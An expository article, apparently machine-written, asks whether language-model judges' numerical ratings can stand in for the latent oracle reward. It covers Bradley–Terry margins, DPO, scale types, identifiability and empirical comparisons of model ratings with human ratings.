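# Can language models' numerical quality ratings stand in for an oracle reward?

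## Ratings, rewards and margins: the background

In machine learning, a judge is a language model used to evaluate an answer, usually one written by another language model. Developers use judges because most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but no program can tell whether a letter of condolence is good, and paying people to read thousands of letters is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model) and tested it against human judgments. On pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

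That result concerns which of two answers is better. Judges can also give numerical ratings, and much current practice assumes that an 8 means the same for a poem as for a tax question, that the step from 6 to 8 is twice as large as the step from 6 to 7, or both. These assumptions go beyond ranking, and neither is obviously true.

### One answer at a time, or two

Suppose a child asks why the sky is blue. Answer A is that air scatters blue light more than red light. Answer B is that the sky reflects the sea.

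For a *pointwise rating*, the judge gets the question and one answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt that tells the judge to analyze the answer step by step, then give it a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The judge might write that answer A's explanation is right but thin, and give it an 8. In a separate session, without seeing answer A, it might give answer B a 3.

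In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees both answers at once and returns a verdict of A, B or a tie. Here it would presumably choose A. The ratings put the answers an apparent 5 points apart, but the verdict shows only which one the judge prefers.

Zheng and colleagues described the drawbacks of each format. Comparing every pair of answers soon becomes impractical, since ten answers make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise rating needs only one call per answer, but it can miss subtle differences, and the scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on the order of the answers. When the researchers showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then reversed their order, it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. They therefore counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders.

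According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise ranking is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring matters most when someone needs an absolute judgment, such as when grading a student's solution against a rubric.

### The reward that nobody observes

Preferences matter because developers train chatbots on them, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model that can already follow instructions produces two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a single number, higher for chosen answers than for rejected ones. They then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)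 describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small added layer that outputs one score instead of a next word.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes the usual assumption that people's choices come from a latent reward r*, "which we do not have access to". This is the *oracle reward*, the true quality of an answer written as a number, and the reward model's score is an estimate of it. Nobody has measured an oracle reward, and there is reason to doubt that a poem has one. The assumption is still useful because without a target, a theorist could not say how far off an estimate is or how fast it improves with more data.

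To get from r* to the choices people actually make, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves for ranking sports teams:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r*(A) − r*(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The difference inside the brackets is the *reward margin*, the amount by which one answer's oracle reward exceeds another's for the same prompt. The function σ turns this margin into a probability.

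| Reward margin | Odds in favor of A | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

Each extra unit of margin multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Put another way, the logarithm of the odds equals the margin.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state the assumptions this formula requires. Every answer has a fixed true utility. Each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and picks whichever answer looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases toward the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails.

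The last assumption sets the reward's unit, so a margin of 1 has meaning only relative to how much annotators disagree. If the same annotators became twice as erratic, the better answer in a pair with a margin of 2 would see its share of the votes drop from 88% to 73%, the share previously expected for a margin of 1, although neither answer had changed.

The reward has no natural zero either. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the margins, and so none of the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions produce identical preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is not an absolute measuring device, since its zero is arbitrary for each prompt. *UBP2* (2026) says of preference learning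 more generally that comparisons cannot identify r* itself, only a family of functions that would yield the same verdicts. So if a reward model trained on comparisons within prompts scores a poem at 3 and a tax answer at 2, nothing in its training data supports the claim that the poem is better.

### DPO, and what a preference label leaves out

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It starts from the RLHF objective, which is high reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the optimal solution, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Solving this formula for the reward gives β × log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the answer's probability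 under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The prompt term is hard to compute, but it cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. DPO puts this implied margin into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model to raise the predicted probability that the preferred answers win. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability relative to the starting model and halves the loser's, the implied margin is about 0.14 and the predicted win rate is 53%.

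A DPO training pair records which answer was preferred, but not by how much. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, point out that the label is the same whether both answers are excellent, both are poor, or one is good and the other bad. A learner ought to treat these cases differently, because two excellent answers are both worth imitating.

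The obvious remedy is to have a judge rate both answers and subtract one rating from the other. The difference is the *rating gap*, which is 8 − 3 = 5 for the two answers about the sky. Viano and colleagues treat the rating as an approximation of the annotator's latent reward, and the gap as an estimate of how much better the chosen answer is. They measure the gap's error as the average squared difference between it and the reward margin. They prove that accurate gaps speed up learning, and that this benefit remains under some noise but depends heavily on the quality of the ratings. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with ratings from GPT-4, they consider it reasonable to assume that the error is small.

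Much depends on that assumption, but nobody can compute the error directly, because one of its two terms is r*. The units may not match either. If a rating gap is treated as a reward margin, a gap of 2 points predicts that 88% of people prefer the higher-rated answer, and a gap of 5 predicts more than 99%. Only evidence can show whether readers really split 88 to 12 on pairs rated 8 and 6. A constant multiplier could correct a difference in units, but it would not help if a gap of 2 meant a large difference in one pair and a trivial one in another.

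### What people want the numbers for

The least demanding use of ratings is to choose among answers, as in best-of-n selection, where a system generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied this using GPT-5 to rate four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The choice depends only on which answer scores highest, but if several tie for the top score, the choice among them is left to chance.

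Developers also use scores to prepare training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes pipelines that rank a model's own answers by reward and train only on the best. The gap between two ratings can also determine how much each pair of answers counts in training. In the RLHF textbook's example, the chosen answer scores 5 and the rejected one scores 2, giving a margin of 3 that is used in the loss.

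A rating can also serve directly as the reward. Reinforcement learning had its clearest successes in mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift from such checkers to judges that score answers against weighted rubrics in fields without ground truth. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a judge's scores from 0 to 9. To get a finer signal than a single digit, they used the *expected score*, the average of the possible ratings weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 supplies a reward of 7.4. The coarseness of plain ratings handicaps training. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) observes that many satisfactory answers may share the maximum score even though they differ in ways that matter.

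Last, people compare whole systems, often by averaging each model's ratings over many prompts and comparing the averages. This treats a point as worth the same on every prompt. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, doesn't use ratings. Sun and colleagues cite an analysis of its data covering 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to fit a Bradley–Terry score for each model directly.

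### Three things called an oracle

The literature uses "oracle" loosely, which can make a result sound stronger than it is. Sun and colleagues use it to mean the latent quantity itself. Their first assumption is that "oracle utility values" exist.

Elsewhere the oracle is another model. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) write r* for the latent reward in their equations but measure win rates with an "oracle reward model". This practice comes from earlier work on reward models. Human labels are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) defined the ground truth as the output of one large "gold" reward model and studied how smaller models learned to imitate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does the same with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Liu and colleagues use gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, and call it a gold-standard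 judge or preference oracle.

Landesberg uses "oracle" in yet another way, for whatever reference signal an experiment has available. In the main benchmark, the signal is a stored score between 0 and 1 for each answer. In a mathematics test it is correctness, and in some smaller trials it is labels from another language model, GPT-5.2.

Below, *oracle reward* refers only to r*, the unobserved quantity. A *reference label* is any observable value that an experiment uses in its place, such as a human vote, a gold model's score or a stored number. A judge whose scores closely track a gold model's has matched a reference label, and how close its scores are to r* depends on how good the gold model is.

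### Two things called calibration

"Calibrated" also has two meanings. *Rating calibration* means that a judge's scores match reference scores in level and spread as well as order. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) compared several judges with human annotators who had scored how well conversations went. The judges produced visibly different distributions of scores, and one of them, Qwen2.5, consistently scored too low. Such a judge can still rank conversations well, but the annotators would usually give a higher score to a conversation it rates 6.

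The spread of a judge's ratings can be wrong even when their average level is right. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and one human rater scored the raw and cleaned-up versions of 20 code samples. Their rankings correlated at 0.77, and both nearly always preferred the cleaned-up version, but the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's. They cannot both be right about the size of the improvement, but with one human rater and so few pairs, the study cannot show which was wrong.

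*Probability calibration* is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. If a judge gives a hundred verdicts with 80% confidence, about eighty should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between each bin's confidence and its share of correct verdicts. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied it, along with other measures, to 14 models. The measured error depends partly on where the confidence figure comes from. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 directly for the probability that A beats B, the average error was 0.12. Confidence taken from the probabilities of the judge's output tokens had an error of 0.27.

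A judge can have one kind of calibration without the other, and neither guarantees a good estimate of the reward margin. For example, a judge may be 99% confident that an essay is better than an otherwise identical copy with one misspelled word, and 99% of readers may agree. Two different essays may split readers 75 to 25. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the first pair a margin of 4.6 and the second a margin of 1.1, though most people would say that the second pair differs more in quality.

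## What a rating must satisfy to act as a reward

A judge's ratings can match the oracle reward in some respects and not in others, and which respects matter depends on how the ratings are used. Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to assign numbers to loudness and intelligence. One of them, Stevens (1946), proposed a useful test in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, which was to ask how the numbers could change and still serve their purpose.

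### Order and distance

Stevens's classic example of an ordinal scale is the hardness of minerals. The numbers record only which mineral is harder, so squaring them all, or applying any other increasing function, would lose no information.

On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. A conversion preserves both the order and the equal spacing only if it has the form ax + b with a positive a, like the conversion to Fahrenheit. Squaring doesn't preserve the spacing, since 10, 20 and 30 degrees are evenly spaced but 100, 400 and 900 are not. Narens (1981) points out that choosing a scale type means making an empirical assumption about the thing measured.

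For Stevens, an interval scale also needs some procedure for checking that two differences are equal. Thermometer makers, for example, treat equal expansions of volume as equal differences in temperature. A prompt that asks for a score from 1 to 10 doesn't provide such a procedure. The judge might space its scores evenly anyway, but someone would have to show that it does.

Suppose three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, have oracle rewards of 3, 1 and 0, and a judge rates them 9, 8 and 6. The ratings put the answers in the same order as the rewards but space them differently, because the larger gap is between A and B in the rewards and between B and C in the ratings.

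| Pair | Reward margin | Share of people preferring the first answer | Rating gap | Share predicted if the gap is read as a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 88% | 1 | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |
| A over C | 3 | 95% | 3 | 95% |

The larger difference in ratings corresponds to the smaller difference in rewards, and no choice of a and b can fix this. The line that maps 9 to 3 and 6 to 0 maps 8 to 2, but B's reward is 1. A curve could pass through all three points, but drawing it requires the rewards that the ratings were supposed to replace.

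Errors of this sort can reverse a comparison of averages. If one system always produces B, and another produces A half the time and C half the time, the second has the higher average reward (1.5 against 1) but the lower average rating (7.5 against 8). Stevens warned that averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal, but conceded that psychologists took such averages constantly, often with fruitful results. Averaging judges' ratings seems similarly useful, since a system that gives better answers nearly everywhere will usually have the higher average on any sensible scale. The averages can mislead when the comparison is close or the systems differ in how variable they are.

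### What each use requires

Stevens's test gives a different answer for each use of the scores.

| Use | What has to be right | Changes to the scores that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Order within each prompt | Any increasing function, even a different one for each prompt |
| Filtering a dataset that spans many prompts | Order across all prompts | Any increasing function, if it is the same for every prompt |
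| Weighting training pairs by their gaps, or comparing two models' averages on the same prompts | Relative sizes of differences, in a unit common to all prompts | One multiplier for all scores, and a separate constant for each prompt |
| Serving as the reward in RLHF, or as a margin in the Bradley–Terry formula | Differences in the reward's own unit | A separate constant for each prompt |

Best-of-n selection is the easiest case. It picks A whether the scores are 9, 8 and 6 or 3, 1 and 0.

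If training weights each pair by its rating gap, the preference for B over C counts twice as much as the preference for A over B, when it should count half as much. Multiplying all the gaps by the same number matters less, because the developer can offset it with the learning rate. But in RLHF the multiplier also matters, because the optimal model depends on the reward divided by the penalty strength β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. With β set to 1, training on the oracle rewards would multiply the odds of producing A rather than B by 7.4, and the odds of producing B rather than C by 2.7. Training on the ratings would swap those factors. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the zero point does not matter here, since adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal model unchanged.

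The common unit matters when training improves one answer at the expense of another. Suppose a change gains a point on a medical question and loses a point on a poem. If a point is worth more on medical questions, the change is an improvement, but the total rating stays the same. This error can occur even if the judge's scale is evenly spaced within each prompt.

Filtering a dataset by score depends on each prompt's zero point, since adding a constant to one prompt's scores can push all its answers into the selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each. They scored the answers with six reward models and kept the top 30% of the whole pool. The kept answers averaged between 3.20 and 3.33 on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. When they subtracted from each score the average score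 of twelve other answers to the same prompt, the rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but the kept answers' average helpfulness fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. With two language models as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, it fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

The prompt-level part of the scores thus held information about quality, but it was not accurate in general. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, human ratings showed almost no systematic difference between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores.

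A training choice that improves how a model orders answers within a prompt can worsen how it places prompts on one scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two sets of small models that differed only in whether they had each prompt's average human rating as an extra target. The models without this target ordered slightly more pairs correctly, 76.1% against 75.3%, but the answers they selected from the pool were 0.12 points worse.

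### What comparisons can reveal about r*

If ratings might have the wrong spacing, we could instead infer rewards from people's choices. How well this can work depends on whether the preference model is identifiable. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a preference model as identifiable if infinite, exhaustive preferences would be enough to infer a reward function that leads to the same behavior as the true one.

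Suppose 88% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these shares imply reward differences of 2 between A and B and 1 between B and C. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit, and the only other rewards that fit come from adding the same constant to all three, because any two reward functions that fit the same data agree on every difference.

Each prompt has its own zero point because scores learned from comparisons are comparable only between items that comparisons connect, a general rule given in *ResponseRank* (2025). The paper adds that similar training comparisons can provide this connection when a model learns from features of the answers. This may explain why reward models trained only on comparisons did well at filtering. If responses that fail to answer lose votes on many prompts, a network that scores every prompt may learn to score such responses low on all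 of them, though the training objective doesn't guarantee that scores will be comparable across prompts.

All this assumes that a suitable reward exists. In the example, the first two shares imply that 95% prefer A to C. If the actual share were different, no Bradley–Terry reward would fit. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses the extreme case, in which preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives the exact condition, which is that the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle of answers. Meeting this condition does not make the fitted reward a measure of quality, because a systematic preference for concise answers or familiar formats can also meet it and become part of the reward.

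The margins also depend on the link function, the curve that turns a margin into a probability. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve, but a normal curve is about as plausible. If one pair splits voters 99.9 to 0.1 and another splits them 88 to 12, the same votes make the first margin 3.5 times the second under the logistic curve and 2.6 times under the normal curve.

Assuming the wrong link function distorts estimates of how far apart two options are much more than estimates of which is better. In the control tasks of *Sign-SZPO* (2025), an earlier algorithm that assumed the wrong link function still learned meaningful behavior. The paper attributes this to the algorithm correctly estimating which option was better, even though its estimate of the difference could be arbitrary.

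Kallus (2025) shows in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that the link need not be known in advance. Suppose an increasing function m distorts each true margin t into m(t). Margins must add up, so the distorted margin from A to C must equal the sum of those from A to B and from B to C. If the true margins are 2 from A to B and 1 from B to C, for example, then m(3) = m(2) + m(1). When each prompt has three or more answers, and the margins vary enough for this constraint to apply at every size, m can only be multiplication by a constant. The data therefore determine all the margins up to one common unit.

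The same reasoning gives a test for judges. Rating gaps add up because they are differences between ratings. So if the same increasing curve relates the rating gap to the share of people who prefer the higher-rated answer for every pair on every prompt, the gaps must be proportional to the reward margins. The judge in the example fails this test because its gap of 1 goes with an 88% share, while its gap of 2 goes with only 73%.

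The criterion assumes that one link holds for all pairs, which is doubtful, since people may judge jokes more erratically than arithmetic. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that if the noise can vary from answer to answer, preferences alone no longer identify the rewards. An 88% share might reflect a large margin and noisy judgments, or a small margin and steady ones. To resolve this, the paper adds two absolute thresholds, or anchors, and uses the probability that an answer's perceived quality exceeds each of them. With normally distributed noise, this gives two equations for each answer's two unknowns, its reward and its noise. Pointwise ratings could in principle supply such anchors, since each one places an answer relative to a standard, but only if that standard stays the same across prompts, which is part of what is in question.

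### The case for asking how much

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that inferring rewards from verdicts is a mistake, because developers need cardinal feedback, meaning numbers that express how much an improvement is worth. In their example, model A corrects a critical medical error, which is worth 100. Model B does better on two other prompts through tidier spelling and style, improvements worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three prompts even though model A is far better overall.

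No algorithm using only ordinal verdicts can pick the best available model in every case. In the proof, two models differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one. Two developers agree on the better answer to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their verdicts are identical, so the algorithm must recommend the same model to both, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

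The proof is sound, but how much it matters depends partly on two premises. The first is that training has to sacrifice some prompts for others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, so sacrifices do happen. The second is that a developer's preferences between models reduce to a sum of rewards over prompts, which excludes a developer who cares about consistency between answers.

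The third premise is that the data contain only order. A defender of Bradley–Terry would reply that vote shares also show how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum object that correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice would both win nearly every vote, even though the second correction matters far more. This sharper form of the misspelled-essay problem is a strong objection. Their other objection, that most datasets contain only one vote per pair, too few to estimate a share, is weaker because a reward model can pool votes from similar pairs.

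The theorem can still apply to numerical ratings. If a rating point can be worth more on one prompt than on another, the two developers could accept the same ratings for every answer and still weigh the prompts differently, and the proof would still hold. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales, arguing that a 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a 1 out of 5.

They propose using money instead. Five labelers stated the most they would pay to get the better answer rather than the worse one, and produced more than 25,000 judgments. For a question about data structures where the worse answer was only a spreadsheet error code, the figure was 6.34. For two accurate answers about the nuclear family, one of them more formal and informative, it was 0.13. Labelers reported that the extra question made each item take only 6–10% longer.

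Dollar amounts provide a common unit only if each extra dollar is worth the same to a labeler, which Whitfill and Slocum assume. Their labelers only stated what they would pay, though the paper cites evidence that stated and real payments are not very different. To put labelers on one scale, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's figures by that person's standard deviation, which would erase a real difference if one labeler cared more about answer quality than another. On a small set of shared items, agreement between labelers was about 67%.

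Two of their arguments against Bradley–Terry from these data are less persuasive. They observe that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution, but Bradley–Terry's logistic assumption concerns noise in judging a given pair, not how margins vary from pair to pair. They also report that a model trained on payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on verdicts, which is unsurprising because only the first model had learned from payments.

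A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which the payment-based method got 92% right and DPO 33%. So verdicts were usually enough, and payments helped in the few cases where the size of the wins mattered more than their number.

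Full-scale training showed a similar pattern. On held-out pairs, training with payments favored the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for DPO. Weighting each pair by its stated payment raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. Payments barely improved the ordering overall, but they shifted the errors toward pairs with smaller payments.

### When finer labels provably help

A less ambitious proposal is to keep comparisons but let annotators choose labels such as "slightly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn each label into a number between 0 and 1 and train the reward model to predict it. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the first answer.

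The theory's one condition is that, for every pair, the average label must equal the share of the population that prefers the first answer. If 80% prefer it and the available labels are 0, 0.5 and 1, annotators could meet this condition by choosing 0.5 in 40% of cases and 1 in the other 60%.

Under this condition, finer labels lead to the same ideal reward model as yes-or-no labels, but with less noise. A yes-or-no label is like a coin flip weighted by the finer label, and training on the finer label removes that randomness. Liu and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise, is then no higher than with yes-or-no labels. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that what a model learns from limited data will apply to new cases.

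In their experiments, a small Llama model reached 76.7% accuracy on an outside benchmark with yes-or-no labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. These labels came from an existing reward model, through a procedure that guarantees they are unbiased. The experiments support the claim that unbiased fine-grained labels help, but they don't test whether real labels are unbiased.

Even human ratings may not meet Liu and colleagues' condition, which they describe as no stricter than the usual one for yes-or-no labels. If annotators are a random sample of the population and vote honestly, the average yes-or-no label automatically matches the population share. Finer labels carry no such guarantee. Suppose everyone prefers the correctly spelled essay to its misspelled copy, and everyone sensibly calls it "slightly better", a label worth 0.75. The average label is then 0.75, even though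 the true share is 100%.

The condition is harder for a judge to meet, because someone must first convert its rating gaps into predicted vote shares, and the prediction must then be right on average for each pair separately. Probability calibration is not enough, because it averages over many pairs. A judge could overrate long answers and underrate short ones and still be right on 75% of the verdicts it gives with 75% confidence.

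Liu and colleagues name their condition after the "wisdom of the crowd" and illustrate it with a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The errors canceled because some guesses were too high and others too low. Asking one judge the same question 787 times would average out its random variation but not its biases, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a trained teacher model's outputs are generally biased. If a judge assigns 0.75 to pairs on which people split 60 to 40, a reward model trained on those labels will learn a margin of 1.1 instead of 0.4, and more labels from the same judge will only bring its estimate closer to 1.1.

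The two proposals also conflict on the misspelled essay. Whitfill and Slocum would want a small number for that pair because little is at stake, while Liu and colleagues would need a number near 1 because almost everyone agrees on which essay is better. Asking a judge how much better one answer is doesn't specify which of these quantities to estimate, and a judge that estimated one perfectly would still be wrong about the other.

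## How model ratings compare with human ratings

Researchers usually check a model judge's scores by comparing them with people's, often by computing a correlation. Suppose people rate three answers 4, 6 and 8. One judge scores them 2, 4 and 6, each two points too low. Another scores them 5, 6 and 7, with the right average but half the spread. Both sets of scores correlate perfectly with the human ones, so readers can't detect either error from the correlation alone. They also can't tell from it whether the judges would give the same scores on a second run.

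Human raters disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier ratings, so a fair test of a model judge is whether it does worse than a second person would.

### Order

Agreement between model and human rankings varies widely by task. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the average of three human raters on an image-generation task, but only 0.17 on an outreach task and 0.16 on an acronym-building task. Results were much better in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), where 36 of the 54 judges tested reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Of those 36, 27 also passed a stricter test by agreeing with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

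A low correlation between model and human ratings may reflect noisy human scores more than a bad model judge. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) put the reliability of a single person's ratings of models' interpretations of what a speaker had said at about 0.5. If ratings follow a bell curve, two raters whose scores correlate at 0.5 will put two randomly chosen answers in the same order only two-thirds of the time.

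Student essays allow a more direct comparison. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Their correlations with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Each essay had only one human score on record, so we can't tell whether a second person would have matched it more closely. A second corpus, of English essays, had scores from two trained raters. Across its four sets of essays, the best judges' correlations with one rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, while the other rater's ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. On one set, the best judge's correlation was higher than the other rater's (0.69 versus 0.62).

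Newer models often agree with human ratings at least as well as human raters agree with each other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities instead of text, on seven datasets of essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes large misses more than small ones. On six datasets, they could also compare each human rater with the average of the others. The four models' average agreement with the human labels was higher than the human raters' on four of the six, slightly lower on one, and far lower on a set of learners' essays (0.18 for the models, 0.50 for the humans). The comparison slightly favors the models, because they were compared with an average that included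 one more human rating and was therefore less noisy.

Model judges are often about as good as a second person at ordering answers, but not on every task. They also tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the models agreed with each other more than with people on all seven datasets. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers, agreement was 0.66 between models and 0.31 between models and people. Noise in the human labels could explain part of the difference, but agreement among several judges is still weak evidence that people would agree with them.

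Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, compared language-model judges' ratings on a 1–10 scale with GPT-4's ratings and with people's. On the BiGGen benchmark, the four larger judges in their main comparison had correlations of about 0.70 with GPT-4 but only about 0.45 with people. On a second benchmark, FLASK, both sets of correlations were around 0.5. The BiGGen figures come from different numbers of answers, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a study that uses GPT-4's ratings as its reference can overstate how well a judge's ratings match people's.

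### Level

Model judges differ far more in their average scores than in how they rank the work. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores in Sunkavalli's study, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Their correlations with the human scores were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53. A developer who compared the two only by correlation would miss the 219-point gap between their average scores on the same essays.

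Trained human raters differ much less than model judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by at most about 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33%. The extremes of 11 judges will naturally be further apart than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large.

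These differences would affect whether students pass. Sunkavalli compared model judges with a trained human rater on one set of essays, using a pass mark of 4 out of 6. The rater passed, but the median judge failed, 66% of all the essays in the set. When the other trained rater took the judge's place, the figure was 4%.

Judges do worse than trained raters on level, but it is less clear whether they do worse than people in general. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) reexamined SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries rated by both experts and crowd workers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Among the experts, alpha was 0.80 on factual consistency but only 0.40 on relevance. Between experts and crowd workers, it was never above 0.25. Trained raters may agree on level because they were taught the same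 conventions. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that their judges missed such conventions, since the judges' rubrics may have left out some of what the human raters knew.

Older models usually rated answers higher than people did. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which tested two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B scored answers 23 points higher than people did on average, and Qwen2.5 7B scored them 9.5 points higher. Llama's typical error was 28 points, so most of its error came from overrating answers.

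Newer judges are often too harsh instead. Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored below the human reference on the Portuguese essays, and all three of Rao and Callison-Burch's language models scored below the human raters on six of seven datasets. More expensive models from the same companies did the same. But *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that four of five recent judges were more lenient than human experts. GPT-5.4's typical score was the closest to the experts'. Grok 4.3's average was only slightly too high, but it made large errors in both directions on individual answers.

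The tasks in these studies differ, so the results don't establish a general shift from generous to harsh ratings, but they do show that newer models' ratings have not converged on human ratings. In Sunkavalli's study, three versions of Claude Sonnet scored the same ENEM essays. Version 4 averaged 101 points below the human scores, version 4.5 averaged 56 below, and version 4.6 averaged 189 below. The correlations were nearly the same, at 0.51, 0.51 and 0.53. Upgrading from 4.5 to 4.6 in the middle of a project would have lowered the average score for the same essays by 133 points.

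A model that ranks answers well can still score poorly on exact agreement with human ratings if its own ratings are consistently too high or too low. On HelpSteer2, the best of Rao and Callison-Burch's three language models gave exactly the human rating 55% of the time. A baseline that gave every answer the same rating, and so could not rank them, matched the human rating 60% of the time.

*Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar case with two real judges. On summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7, Llama 3.1 70B's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human ratings, compared with 0.14 for JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for judging. But JudgeLM's ratings were closer to the human ones, off by 1.6 points on average compared with 1.9 for Llama's. Llama is the better choice for picking the best summary, and JudgeLM for estimating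 the human score, at least until someone corrects Llama's scores against human ones.

### Spread and ties

Girrbach and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether judges use enough of the rating scale. They took 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a training dataset that pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, and had 12 models, three of them trained specifically to judge, rate each answer on its own. The judges nearly always gave chosen answers high ratings, often above 8 on a 1–10 scale, but they rated rejected answers only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B gave rejected answers an average rating between 7 and 8.

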